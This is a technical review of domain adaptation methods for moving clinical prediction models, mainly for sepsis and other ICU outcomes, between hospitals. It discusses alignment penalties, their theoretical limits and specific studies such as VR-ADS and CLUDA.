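Suppose the encoder gives each patient two numbers. At the source hospital, both have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.5. At the target, the variances are 1 and 2, and the covariance is 0.1. The variances differ by 0 and 1, and the covariance, which appears twice in the covariance matrix, differs by 0.4. The squared differences add up to 0 + 1 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 1.32, and dividing by 4 × 2² gives a penalty of 0.0825. If training brought the target's second variance down to 1.2 and its covariance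 up to 0.4, the penalty would fall to about 0.004.

This version of CORAL does not compare averages. If every target patient's numbers were three units higher than a similar source patient's, the covariances would still match and the penalty would be zero. The version in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) also matches the averages.

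### Training against a discriminator

Adversarial alignment has no fixed formula for the difference between hospitals. A second network, the discriminator, learns to find it:

1. The encoder processes a batch of patients from both hospitals.
2. The classifier predicts the outcome for the source patients, and its errors adjust both the classifier and the encoder.
3. The discriminator guesses which hospital each patient came from, and its errors adjust the discriminator so that it guesses better.
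4. The same correction passes back to the encoder with its sign reversed, so the encoder changes in the direction that makes the discriminator guess worse.

Ozyurt, Feuerriegel and Zhang (2022), in *Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Time Series*, write step 4 as a layer R between the encoder and the discriminator, with R(x) = x and dR/dx = −I. Values pass forward through it unchanged, and corrections passing back change sign. The encoder therefore minimises

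prediction error − λ × discriminator error,

where λ sets the strength of the alignment. With equal numbers of patients from each hospital, a discriminator that can do no better than 50:50 has a log loss of 0.69. A stronger discriminator might still find a difference, so this doesn't prove that the representations match.

Training can stall when the discriminator separates the hospitals almost perfectly, because the correction it sends back can shrink to nearly nothing. *AdaDiag* (Zhang, Chen and Bui, 2022) therefore has the discriminator give each patient a score instead of guessing the hospital, and uses the gap between the two hospitals' average scores as the penalty. It keeps the discriminator's weights between −0.01 and 0.01, since otherwise the discriminator could widen the gap just by scaling up every score.

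### Training with and without local outcomes

These penalties can be calculated without knowing which patients developed sepsis, so a hospital can align its charts with the source hospital's before it has any reliable outcomes. Researchers call this unsupervised domain adaptation. Training minimises the source hospital's prediction error plus λ times the penalty. In supervised domain adaptation, the target hospital also supplies outcomes, and the sum also includes its prediction error.

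The extra term helps prevent alignment from making the target hospital's septic patients look like its stable ones. If that happens, the model's error on the target hospital's patients rises, and training works to reduce it. Without local outcomes, the training loss would not reflect the mistake.

A hospital may know that some patients had the outcome without being sure whether the others did. *Predicting Partially Observed Long-Term Outcomes with Adversarial Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation* describes a method for this situation. It aligns the hospitals' patient data overall and uses the known cases to correct for differences between hospitals in how the outcome relates to the inputs.

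Choosing λ and other settings is also hard without outcomes. In *When Wellness Stress Detection Enters Healthcare Workflows*, a study of wrist sensors, four label-free methods failed to restore useful accuracy on new groups of people. One method beat a single-feature predictor on data from nurses (AUROC 0.574 against 0.553), but only with a setting chosen by its score on the nurses' own labels, a choice that a hospital without outcomes couldn't make.

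### The theory behind alignment

Alignment draws on a result that Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2007. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, restate it. Leaving out a term for limited sample size, it comes to

target error ≤ source error + D + J.

D measures how much the two hospitals' patients differ in ways the chosen type of model can detect. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of models of that type, between how often the pair disagrees at one hospital and how often it disagrees at the other. J is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model of that type could reach.

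With a source error of 8%, a D of 12 points and a J of 5 points, the target error can't exceed 25%. Alignment that cut D to 2 points would lower this limit to 15% if J stayed the same. Developers can estimate D from charts alone, which makes alignment attractive. But J depends on outcomes at both hospitals, and alignment can increase it.

Zhao and colleagues show this with a one-dimensional example, which also works with white cell counts. Suppose patients at a general hospital have counts spread evenly between 10 and 20 billion per litre, and those above 15 have sepsis. At a cancer centre, counts are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and patients below 5 have sepsis. A model that flags counts below 5 or above 15 classifies every patient correctly.

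Now suppose the encoder subtracts 10 from every count above 10. Both hospitals' values run evenly from 0 to 10, so the alignment is perfect. But a value of 2 means sepsis at the cancer centre and no sepsis at the general hospital, so any prediction for it will be wrong at one of them. J has risen from 0 to 100%, and a classifier that fits the general hospital perfectly is wrong about every patient at the cancer centre. The original counts satisfied the definition of covariate shift because no count had different risks at the two hospitals, but the encoded values do not.

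*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) also argues that forcing representations to match is too strict when two populations only partly overlap, and it gives examples where training on the source data alone works better. For example, if one hospital treats no cancer patients, a cancer centre's patients have no counterparts there to be matched with.

### Hospitals with different sepsis rates

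Perfect alignment limits accuracy when outcome rates differ. Sepsis occurred in 71 of every 1,000 encounters that Wong's team studied in Oregon and in 22 of every 1,000 at MetroHealth. If the two hospitals' representations match exactly, a shared classifier with a shared threshold flags the same share of patients at both. If it flags 71 per 1,000, at least 49 of those alerts at MetroHealth are false. If it flags 22, it misses at least 49 septic patients per 1,000 in Oregon. At any rate in between, the false alerts at MetroHealth and the missed cases in Oregon still add up to at least 49.

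With perfect alignment, the combined error rate is therefore at least 4.9 points, more than half the 9.3 points for a model that never flags anyone.

Zhao and colleagues' lower bound also covers imperfect alignment:

source error + target error ≥ ½ (d_outcomes − d_representations)²

Each d is a Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The bound applies when the outcomes differ at least as much as the representations. For Oregon and MetroHealth under perfect alignment, it gives only about 0.5 points, far below the 4.9 from counting, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be the tightest possible. The bound matters because better alignment raises it. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that align representations while minimising source error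 "fundamentally flawed" when outcome rates differ.

Zhao and colleagues also trained adversarial networks on three sets of digit images that contained the digits in different proportions. Accuracy on the new set rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the original set kept improving. A hospital without outcome data could not measure this decline, so it would not know when to stop training.

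The floor applies to yes-or-no alerts with a shared threshold, not to AUROC. An encoder that replaced each patient's risk with their rank among patients at the same hospital would align the two hospitals perfectly and keep each hospital's patients in the right order. Each hospital could then set its own threshold. Calibration would still suffer, because the average predicted risk would be the same at both hospitals even though the true rates differ.

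One way to reduce the conflict is to align only patients without the outcome. *Adversarial domain adaptation for false-positive reduction in hospital-to-robotic echocardiographic screening* tested this on heart ultrasound images. Specificity (the share of normal cases correctly left unflagged) was 89.3% when the alignment used only normal hospital cases, 86.1% when it used all cases, and 65.7% with no adaptation. The test had only 15 subjects, so the 3-point advantage over using all cases could easily be chance.

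### Five strategies on 216,536 intensive care stays

Tranchellini and colleagues compared alignment with the simpler alternatives, using local outcomes throughout. In their data, sepsis occurred in 4.6% of 123,413 stays from eICU, 5.2% of 63,425 from MIMIC-IV and 6.3% of 29,698 from HiRID. These rates are similar, so the conflict between alignment and differing outcome rates was probably mild.

The inputs differed more, with 7 to 18 variables showing medium or large differences between each pair of databases. The researchers also identified five variables whose distributions were distinct in all three databases: band neutrophils, ionised calcium, the oxygen fraction, methaemoglobin and urine output. Another seven, including mean arterial pressure, breathing rate and albumin, were distributed differently in the Swiss database than in the two American ones.

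They trained three kinds of network: a convolutional network (CNN), which detects short patterns in time; InceptionTime, a deeper convolutional design; and an LSTM. Each predicted sepsis six hours ahead from six-hour windows of data. They transferred models between HiRID and each American database, in both directions. They left out transfers between MIMIC-IV and eICU because they couldn't rule out that the two share patients.

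| Strategy | What the developer needs | How training works |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Source model | No further training |
| Fine-tuning | Source model, local data | Updates only the final, fully connected layers and freezes the rest |
| Retraining | Source model, local data | Updates every weight, starting from the source model's values |
| Target training | Local data | Starts from scratch |
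| Supervised domain adaptation | Source and local data | Minimises source error + target error + λ × MMD or CORAL |
| Fusion | Source and local data | Pools the two datasets with no penalty |

The paper treats fine-tuning and retraining as two forms of transfer learning. Many other researchers would call both fine-tuning, but the paper's criticism of fine-tuning applies only to updating the last layers.

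To simulate hospitals of different sizes, the researchers used 5%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the target's training stays. The table shows the CNNs' AUROCs for the two simplest strategies.

| Target | Imported model, unchanged | Local training, 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiRID (24,055 training stays) | 0.676 from MIMIC-IV, 0.689 from eICU | 0.567 | 0.679 | 0.675 | 0.699 | 0.748 |
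| MIMIC-IV (51,373) | 0.665 from HiRID | 0.523 | 0.686 | 0.718 | 0.751 | 0.750 |
| eICU (99,963) | 0.610 from HiRID | 0.624 | 0.630 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.702 |

A CNN trained on local data outperformed the imported one with about 5,000 stays in each American database, but it took about 12,000 stays in HiRID to outperform both imported models.

The researchers then grouped the results by the number of local stays and ranked the strategies.

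- With up to 8,000 stays, retraining did best and fusion came second. Both beat fine-tuning and the unchanged model by up to 14% in AUROC.
- With 8,000 to 32,000 stays, MMD and CORAL did best. They improved AUROC by 3% to 8% over retraining and fine-tuning, and their results varied least.
- With more than 32,000 stays, retraining was best for CNNs. Across all three kinds of network, fusion had the highest AUROC and target training the highest normalised AUPRC.

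Fine-tuning did consistently worse than the leading strategies. Freezing the early layers preserves the source hospital's encoder, including whatever it learned about that hospital's charting, so its output may give a new last layer too little useful information. The comparison isn't fully controlled, though. The researchers also lowered the learning rate and increased dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network to prevent overfitting) for retraining, but not for fine-tuning.

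The size groups also contain different hospitals. HiRID supplies three of the seven subsets in the middle group and none in the largest. In the largest group, the only outside data came from HiRID, the smallest database, so it isn't surprising that it added little. A hospital with 40,000 stays of its own might gain more from a source with 100,000 stays.

Run-to-run variation could account for some of the smaller differences. The researchers used the same random seed for every model, and HiRID's test set had only 170 stays with sepsis. On MIMIC-IV, the local CNN's score fell from 0.751 with half the training data to 0.736 with three quarters, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Alignment's average lead in the middle group is larger than this drop, and a significance test supported it.

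Tranchellini and colleagues list several other limits. The study tested models only on past records. They tried two simple penalties and no adversarial method, and applied the same λ to every variable, although some variables differed far more than others. They treated sepsis labels as equivalent across databases. All the data came from well-equipped adult ICUs in the United States and Switzerland. The study also focused on how much data a hospital has rather than on missing values.

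The inputs included a missing-value flag for every variable, so the penalties could have reduced differences in charting, in patients or in both, and the results don't show which. The study also doesn't report calibration, the measure that alignment is most likely to worsen when the hospitals' sepsis rates differ.

### Boston and Los Angeles

Alignment without local outcomes has produced smaller and less consistent gains. Zhang and colleagues' AdaDiag uses the sequence of abnormal laboratory results from a patient's earlier visits to predict heart failure at the next visit. They moved it between MIMIC-IV and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). They first trained the encoder to fill in hidden test codes in unlabelled records from both hospitals, then added adversarial alignment.

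| AUROC | MIMIC-IV to UCLA | UCLA to MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Imported, no alignment | 0.682 | 0.673 |
| Imported, adversarial alignment | 0.709 | 0.696 |
| Trained at the target hospital | 0.817 | 0.800 |

Alignment closed about a fifth of the gap between the transferred and locally trained models in both directions. The researchers scored the locally trained models on the same patients they used to choose the best one, so the true gap may be a little smaller.

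Later, 27.7% of MIMIC-IV patients and 16.4% of UCLA patients developed heart failure, so if a perfectly aligned model used one threshold, its error rates at the two hospitals would add up to at least 11.3 percentage points. AUROC could still improve, as it did here, because this minimum doesn't limit AUROC and the alignment was only partial, with λ at 0.2. The hospitals shared only 139 laboratory codes, out of 1,218 at UCLA and 272 in MIMIC-IV, so some of the remaining gap may come from codes that no encoder could match.

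### Boston and Amsterdam

Ozyurt and colleagues' method, CLUDA, combines a discriminator with contrastive learning. It makes two altered copies of each patient's record by cropping the history, cutting out stretches, deleting whole variables and adding noise. Training moves the two copies' representations closer together and those of different patients further apart. It also moves each target patient closer to the most similar source patient. The alterations resemble gaps in a chart, so they might make the encoder less sensitive to charting habits, although the researchers didn't test this.

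They moved models between MIMIC-IV and AmsterdamUMCdb without using the target's outcomes. Decompensation here means death within the next 24 hours.

| AUROC | Decompensation, Boston to Amsterdam | Decompensation, Amsterdam to Boston | Mortality, Boston to Amsterdam | Mortality, Amsterdam to Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.771 | 0.745 | 0.709 | 0.774 |
| CORAL | 0.774 | 0.768 | 0.715 | 0.777 |
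| VRADA, an earlier adversarial network | 0.773 | 0.764 | 0.726 | 0.778 |
| CLUDA | 0.791 | 0.774 | 0.739 | 0.789 |
| Trained at the target hospital | 0.813 | 0.831 | 0.721 | 0.831 |

CLUDA closed a quarter to a half of the gap in three of the four moves. In the fourth, it beat the model trained in Amsterdam, probably because Amsterdam had fewer patients. CORAL and VRADA helped much less, except for decompensation in Boston.

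When Ozyurt and colleagues moved mortality models between age groups within MIMIC-IV, the average AUROC was 0.750 without adaptation and 0.773 with CLUDA. Of the ten other alignment methods they tried, six averaged below 0.750 and the best reached 0.756. When they tested CLUDA's parts separately on sensor data, the contrastive training contributed more than the discriminator. These results suggest that plain alignment is unlikely to help much.

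### Changes over time at one hospital

Guo and colleagues treated different years at the same Boston hospital as different hospitals. Four hours after a patient entered intensive care, their networks predicted death, sepsis, a long stay and the need for a ventilator. A sepsis model trained on data from 2008 to 2010 had an AUROC up to 0.090 lower on patients from 2017 to 2019 than a model trained on data from those later years.

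Training on all years from 2008 to 2016 recovered some of this loss. The researchers then added CORAL, MMD or adversarial alignment, using up to 1,500 unlabelled patients from 2017 to 2019. Some aligned models did slightly better than ordinary training on the same years and others slightly worse. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the ordinary model and the adversarially aligned model each missed three cases, but the ordinary model raised 29 false alarms and the aligned model raised 28.

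Ordinary training left room to improve, scoring up to 0.071 below a model trained on the latest years. When the researchers tuned the alignment weight λ, the best values tended to be so small that alignment hardly affected training, and larger values didn't help. One possible explanation is that the relationship between the inputs and the outcomes had changed, which an encoder that makes old and new patients look alike can't correct.

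### Recent uses of unlabelled local records

Newer methods are designed to lose less information. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare*, reduce the MMD between hospitals but keep a separate component for their differences, so that clinicians can see which medical concepts the alignment sets aside. They report better predictions than most alignment methods on two health-record datasets. The method assumes covariate shift. Its inputs are the medical codes from each visit rather than hourly measurements, so the results show little about charting frequency.

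A hospital can also use its unlabelled records without aligning them to another hospital's. *SLICES* (2026), a benchmark for intensive care data, tests masked pretraining, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of a record before it is trained on any outcomes. Developers then fine-tune it on labelled local patients. For hospital deaths in eICU, the AUPRC was 0.495 after pretraining on eICU's own records, 0.485 after pretraining on MIMIC-IV and 0.474 with no pretraining. For acute kidney injury, the order reversed, at 0.519, 0.532 and 0.554. Pretraining on eICU's own records instead of MIMIC-IV therefore raised the AUPRC by about 0.01 for deaths and did not raise it for kidney injury.

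Outcomes from a few local patients may help more than aligning the two hospitals' data. In *AutoAdapt*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) adapted networks trained on Boston bedside waveforms to another intensive care unit, using 64 labelled patients for each task. Their method compares combinations of source network, number of updated layers and type of input, and weights each combination by how well it predicts labelled patients held out in turn. If the evidence is too weak, it uses a default. Its average AUROC across six tasks was 0.701, compared with 0.656 for the best alternative. This result is probably optimistic because they developed the method on the same unit, but the method also beat the alternatives on MIMIC-IV with only one to six positive patients per task.

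Half of the 64 patients had the outcome. At a 5% sepsis rate, a hospital would need about 640 stays to find 32 patients with sepsis, roughly half the smallest local sample that Tranchellini and colleagues tried.

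## Separating shared patterns from hospital-specific ones

An alignment penalty acts on every difference between two hospitals' records, whatever its cause. In 2020, Khoshnevisan and Chi argued that this suits differences between patients but not differences in data collection, which they call systematic bias. They argue that aligning the effects of data collection contaminates the shared representation of both hospitals' patients, so they want a network to represent those effects separately for each hospital.

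Differences in charting frequency could cause this. Suppose a patient's blood pressure drops for an hour and then recovers. At their average charting rates, Mayo Clinic's staff would usually record the dip, while Christiana Care's would miss it about three times in four. An encoder that must make the two hospitals' patients look alike can do so by ignoring short dips, since Christiana's charts contain so few. The representation would no longer reveal which hospital a patient came from, but it would also omit a warning sign that Mayo's nurses had recorded.

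### The variational recurrent network

Khoshnevisan and Chi built their model from variational recurrent neural networks (VRNNs), partly because these cope with missing values. A VRNN assumes that a patient has a hidden state, z, behind the measurements, and it keeps a memory, h, of the stay so far. At each time step it does four things:

1. From the memory alone, it forms an expectation of the hidden state, in the form of a bell curve with a mean and a spread.
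2. It reads the new measurements, x, revises the bell curve and draws a value of z from it.
3. It tries to reconstruct the measurements from z and the memory.
4. It updates the memory with z and x.

Training minimises, summed over the stay,

reconstruction loss = D(revised curve ‖ expected curve) − log p(x | z, h),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the network expected a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the new readings only narrow the curve to 0.5, D is 0.32. If they also move the mean to 1, D is 0.82. The second part charges the network for reconstructing the measurements badly, so the hidden state moves only when moving it explains the new readings better.

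*Variational Recurrent Adversarial Deep Domain Adaptation* (Purushotham, Carvalho and colleagues, 2017) combines a variational recurrent neural network with a discriminator. The model, VRADA, predicts the outcome from the hidden state at the last time step, while its encoder is trained to stop the discriminator from identifying which group the patient came from. Training requires outcomes only from the source group.

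The main tests of VRADA moved models between age groups, not hospitals. The models predicted death among adults with acute respiratory failure in MIMIC-III, and the tests covered all 12 possible moves between four age groups. The results below are averages over those moves.

| Model | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Plain neural network | 0.543 |
| Plain neural network with a discriminator | 0.544 |
| LSTM with a discriminator | 0.695 |
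| VRADA | 0.725 |

Adding a discriminator to the plain network did not improve it. The jump in performance came with the recurrent network, and Purushotham and colleagues report no AUROC for an LSTM without a discriminator, so the adversarial training may have contributed little. VRADA's lead over the LSTM with a discriminator is also doubtful. For each pair of age groups, the main comparison uses the best score from three ways of training VRADA. Each way alone averages between 0.695 and 0.700, about the same as the LSTM.

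The reconstruction term seems to matter, since the average fell to 0.615 without it. Four further transfers, from the Boston adults to 398 children in Los Angeles, changed both the patients' ages and the hospital. VRADA averaged 0.636 on these, against 0.590 for the LSTM.

### One global network and two local ones

Khoshnevisan and Chi's full model, VR-ADS, uses three VRNNs. They pre-train a local network on Christiana's visits and another on Mayo's, and a global network then processes the visits from both systems. Training adds up four terms:

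total = reconstruction loss + prediction error + λ × Wasserstein gap + β × overlap,

where λ and β set how much the last two count.

| Term | What it penalises | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction loss | Losing track of the patient's measurements | A hidden state that omits the course of the illness |
| Prediction error | Wrong predictions of septic shock | A faithful summary that is no use for warning |
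| Wasserstein gap | Differences between the hospitals' global representations | A global network that learns which hospital it is looking at |
| Overlap | Similarity between a patient's global and local representations | Local networks that merely repeat the global one |

The Wasserstein gap works like AdaDiag's penalty. It is the largest difference in average score that the discriminator can produce when its scores may change only gradually as the representation changes. If every Christiana patient's representation were three units from every Mayo patient's, the gap would be 3, and halving that distance would halve the gap.

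The overlap term pushes the global and local representations toward being orthogonal. To compute it, developers usually multiply each of a patient's global numbers by each of that patient's local numbers, add up each product across patients, and square the totals. Suppose four patients have global values of 1, −1, 1 and −1. If their local values are 1, 1, −1 and −1, the products sum to zero and there is no penalty. If their local values match the global ones, the sum is 4 and the penalty is 16.

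This only rules out linear overlap. If the global values are −2, −1, 1 and 2 and the local values are 4, 1, 1 and 4, their products also sum to zero, although each local value is the square of the global one. A local network could therefore duplicate much of the global network's information without incurring a penalty.

A more basic problem with the pre-training is that a network trained only on Christiana's records has no way to distinguish patterns specific to Christiana from those shared with other hospitals. Blood pressure falls before shock in both Delaware and Minnesota, and each local network probably learns to represent the fall. The overlap penalty could then push the global network away from a pattern the hospitals share. Training to reduce prediction error counteracts this, to an extent that depends on λ, β and the details of training.

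### Septic shock at Christiana and Mayo

Khoshnevisan and Chi compared ten models at predicting septic shock 24 to 48 hours ahead. They used 1,530 to 2,132 visits from each system, out of more than 330,000 in the two sets of records. These are the main results at 48 hours.

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained on one system | 0.709 and 0.714 |
| Trained on both systems pooled | 0.749 |
| VRADA | 0.757 |
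| VR-ADS | 0.793 |

Simply pooling the two systems' data, which needs no new method, produced nearly half of the total gain. Aligning them with VRADA added 0.008, and VR-ADS added another 0.036.

Khoshnevisan and Chi credit that last step to the separation. But VR-ADS differs from VRADA in its discriminator as well as its local networks, so the full 0.036 can't be attributed to the local networks. Their ablation addresses this with a unification variant, which keeps the global network and drops the local ones. This is the right comparison because the variant aligns everything without separating anything. But the variant is also a smaller model, so the two local networks might help simply by adding capacity. A fairer control would give the variant two extra networks that aren't assigned to any hospital.

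The test set mixed patients from both systems, so it is hard to tell from any of these figures how well a model would perform at one hospital. If each system supplies the same number of patients, half of the comparisons behind AUROC pair a patient with shock at one system with a patient without it at the other. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.80 within each hospital but gives every Mayo patient a score one standard deviation higher. With bell-shaped scores, its AUROC on the mixed set is 0.77. Putting the two hospitals' scores on a common scale would bring it back to 0.80 without improving how the model ranks patients within either hospital.

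The single-system models were also tested on patients from both systems, so their scores of 0.709 and 0.714 measure neither local performance nor transfer to the other system. The comparison doesn't show how a Mayo model performs at Christiana, or the reverse.

VR-ADS was also trained on outcomes from both systems, so it should be compared with retraining an imported model on local patients, which Tranchellini and colleagues found worked best when a hospital had fewer than 8,000 stays. VRADA is a less demanding comparison because it was designed for hospitals without outcome data.

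Khoshnevisan and Chi sampled the visits so that septic shock was equally common in the two systems. This changed little, because the rates were already almost equal. The experiment therefore did not test the conflict between alignment and unequal outcome rates, which would arise with a pair such as Oregon and MetroHealth.

The results also varied widely from run to run. Even without that variation, an AUROC near 0.75 measured on 600 visits, half of them with shock, would be uncertain by about 0.04 in either direction. Testing every model on the same patients makes the comparisons somewhat more precise, but a lead of 0.036 is not large relative to that uncertainty.

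### Did the local networks learn charting habits?

Khoshnevisan and Chi's explanation is that the local networks capture systematic bias and leave the global network free of it. The AUROCs are compatible with this, but also with local networks that learned each hospital's patient mix, treatment habits or laboratory methods.

Two checks would come closer to an answer. A researcher could train a small model to predict how many readings a patient had, first from the local representation and then from the global one. If the explanation is right, the predictions should be good from the local representation and poor from the global one. The researcher could also thin out Mayo's readings to Christiana's rate, as Pike thinned the eICU records, and measure how much each representation changes. If the global one changes as much as the local one, the separation has failed.

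Charting habits are not purely local. Pike found that observation patterns learned from about 200 hospitals still helped at hospitals that had supplied no training data. Part of what a gap in the chart means therefore carries over between hospitals, and a model that treated all charting patterns as hospital-specific would lose that information. A network that compares only two systems, one in Delaware and one in Minnesota, has little chance of distinguishing habits that most hospitals share from those that happen to differ between these two.

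### More systems and minority patients

In a follow-up, *Unifying Domain Adaptation and Domain Generalization for Robust Prediction*, Khoshnevisan and Chi (2021) extended the model to several source systems, again to predict septic shock early, and tried it on three tasks.

On data from three medical systems, the extended model improved predictions at all three. On a system it had not been trained on, it also did better than, or close to, supervised models built for that system. This second result is more relevant than the 2020 experiment to a hospital considering importing a model. An unseen system has no local network, so predictions there presumably rely mostly on the shared part. How impressive the result is depends on how much data the purpose-built models had, since a local model trained on a small sample is easy to match.

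The third task moved the model across systems to racial groups absent from its training data. Khoshnevisan and Chi were concerned that transferred models deteriorate most for minority patients, for whom there is often little data. This is a problem at a system like Mayo, which had few African American patients. They report that the model outperformed the alternatives here too, and attribute this to its handling covariate shift between racial groups and systematic bias between systems at the same time. This explanation needs the same kind of direct check as in the two-system study.

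Both studies come from the same two researchers. Most transfer studies use public intensive care databases, but Christiana's and Mayo's records are not among them, so other groups can't easily rerun the experiments. The idea would not be hard to test on public data, though, for example by pairing the densely charted HiRID with a sparser database.

### Newer ways to split a representation

Later models drop the separate network for each hospital and split one representation instead. ExtraCare, the 2026 model by Hu and colleagues that shows clinicians which concepts alignment sets aside, does this by projection. A second network rebuilds the patient's representation from a small number of active factors. The model then takes the part of the original that points in the same direction as the rebuilt version and subtracts it. If the representation is (3, 4) and the rebuilt version is (4, 0), the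 part along the rebuilt version is (3, 0) and the remainder is (0, 4). (Hu and colleagues measure directions in a geometry that the network learns, but the principle is the same.)

ExtraCare then trains the remainder to identify the hospital or group that the patient came from. This improves on VR-ADS, which has no such term, because researchers can check whether the remainder does identify the hospital or group. But even if it does, the shared part might identify the hospital too. The outcome classifier uses the original representation, and only the MMD penalty acts to reduce the hospital information in it.

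In *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) group patients by diagnosis rather than by hospital. Their method, UdonCare, uses the tree of disease codes in ICD-9, a standard classification. An algorithm decides how finely to divide the tree, for example whether heart failure should form its own group or join other cardiovascular diseases. The model then estimates what is typical of a patient's groups and removes it from the representation. Across four tasks on MIMIC and eICU, it beat the strongest rival's AUPRC by up to 12.8% in relative terms. The method deals with differences in patient mix, but none of its groups correspond to a hospital's charting habits.

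Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, separate selection, meaning which patients end up in a dataset, from measurement, meaning how staff and equipment record them. Suppose 90% of old patients at the source hospital have a disease and 90% of young ones don't, while the pattern is reversed at the target hospital. A model that guesses the disease from age is wrong for 10% of patients at the source and 90% at the target. If a laboratory value rises with both age and disease, a model that first subtracts the effect of age from that value is wrong for 2.3% of patients at both hospitals.

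DISCERN is designed to do this without requiring anyone to identify age as the source of the problem. It compares several source groups, finds the directions in which patients with the same disease state differ from group to group, and gives less weight to evidence along those directions. When Zhu and colleagues reversed the enrolment pattern in two synthetic tests, the correction raised the AUROC for the disease state from 0.043 to 0.883 and from 0.265 to 0.825. (An AUROC near zero means that the uncorrected model ranked patients almost exactly backwards.) When they moved mortality models between eICU and MIMIC-IV, which contain real patient data, DISCERN improved AUROC by 0.036 and 0.035 over ordinary training of a matched model.

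The DISCERN paper describes its hospital experiments as exploratory. Its mathematical guarantee applies to idealised coordinates, and an encoder trained on real records may keep the information about the disease without recovering those coordinates. The guarantee also requires at least three source groups that enrol patients differently, one more than Khoshnevisan and Chi had in 2020, and it assumes that measurement is the same across groups. DISCERN therefore offers a principled way to handle differences between patients, but it doesn't address differences in charting frequency.

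### Two explanations for the same records

All of these models attribute some differences to the patients and others to the hospital. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn et al., 2026) proved that observational records alone can't, in general, determine the correct split.

In their example, a model flags high-risk patients at two hospitals. Suppose each hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 300 have sepsis at hospital A and 700 at hospital B. The flag is wrong for 10% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without. At both hospitals, 80% of patients with sepsis die, compared with 20% of the others.

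| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients with sepsis | 270 | 630 |
| Flagged patients without sepsis | 70 | 30 |
| Deaths among flagged patients | 230 of 340 (67.6%) | 510 of 660 (77.3%) |

Flagged patients are almost 10 percentage points more likely to die at hospital B, although the disease and its course are the same at both hospitals, because a larger share of B's flagged patients have sepsis.

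Suppose instead that the flag is always right, so A has 340 patients with sepsis and B has 660, and B treats them less well. Every count a researcher could extract from the flags, deaths and hospital names would be the same. With more patients, researchers could measure the gap more precisely, but they still couldn't tell which explanation is true.

A separation model faces the same choice with such a gap. It can attribute the difference to the patients and keep one shared relationship between illness and death, or attribute it to the hospital and learn two. The data fit both explanations, so the result depends on the network's design and the weights on its penalties. VR-ADS can still predict well, since a model can be accurate without attributing differences correctly, but this ambiguity weakens the case for interpreting its global part as the patients and its local parts as the charting.

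Studying one hospital at a time doesn't avoid the problem. Shahin and colleagues also consider how much of a laboratory test's predictive information comes from its value and how much from the doctor's decision to order it. The answer depends on the values untested patients would have had, which nobody knows. In a small example, two assumptions about those patients, both consistent with the recorded data, give total information of 0.247 and 0.556 bits.

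The limit applies when researchers use the records without further assumptions. In the two-hospital example, the hospitals could give every patient two different tests for sepsis. If the tests make independent errors and are equally accurate at both sites, a researcher could work out the tests' error rates, the true rates of sepsis, and whether patients with sepsis really die more often at B, because sepsis is more common there. These assumptions are far easier to defend than assumptions about how the two hospitals treat their patients, because laboratory staff can vouch for how an assay performs.

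Even a guess about the flag's error rate helps show how much of the gap a difference in patient mix could explain. If the flag were wrong for only 2% of patients, patient mix could explain at most 2.9 points, and treatment or some other hospital effect would have to account for the rest. Patient mix alone could explain the whole gap only if the error rate were at least 6.3%.

Shahin and colleagues also recommend looking for changes in ordering practice that are unrelated to the patients, such as a new guideline that reaches different wards at different times. For charting frequency, that could mean a hospital that switches from manual to automatic recording one unit at a time. If a model's global representation stayed the same through the switch while its local one changed, that would be the first direct evidence that the separation works as Khoshnevisan and Chi intended.

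## Training on many hospitals at once

It is hard for a model trained on records from only two hospitals to separate the effects of illness from charting habits. Another approach is to train an ordinary model on records from so many hospitals that any new one will resemble some of them. This is the simplest form of domain generalisation, in which the new hospital supplies no data. Its main appeal is that it avoids local work at each new hospital. Pacmed's discharge model runs at three Dutch hospitals using each one's own records, and *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (2025) describes this kind of local work as slow, costly and difficult for hospitals with few patients.

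Suppose 5% of hospitals treat and chart patients much as the new hospital does. The chance that a random set of n training hospitals includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 14% for three hospitals, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. Hospitals that share their records aren't a random sample, though, so the chance may be lower for a small rural hospital.

A similar hospital in the training data helps only if the model can tell which hospital's pattern applies to a patient. In the earlier lactate example, patients with a second test had a 40% risk at one hospital but only a 10% risk at the other, where everyone was retested. If each hospital supplies 1,000 patients, a pooled model that can't tell the hospitals apart predicts a 14% risk for anyone with a second test, which is far too low at the first hospital and somewhat too high at the second.

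### Pooling four intensive care databases

Rockenschaub and colleagues harmonised 334,812 stays from Amsterdam, Bern, Boston and the eICU hospitals, and kept 311,400 of them. They trained neural networks on each database alone and tested them on the others. Then they trained on three databases pooled together and tested on the fourth, repeating this for each combination.

Single-source models lost up to 0.21 of AUROC at a new site, with the largest loss in a kidney injury model moved from Amsterdam to eICU. Models from the two American sources transferred better, especially between those two sources. The pooled models roughly matched the best single-source model for each target, with some exceptions for kidney injury. This is useful because a hospital importing a model usually can't know in advance which single source would suit it best.

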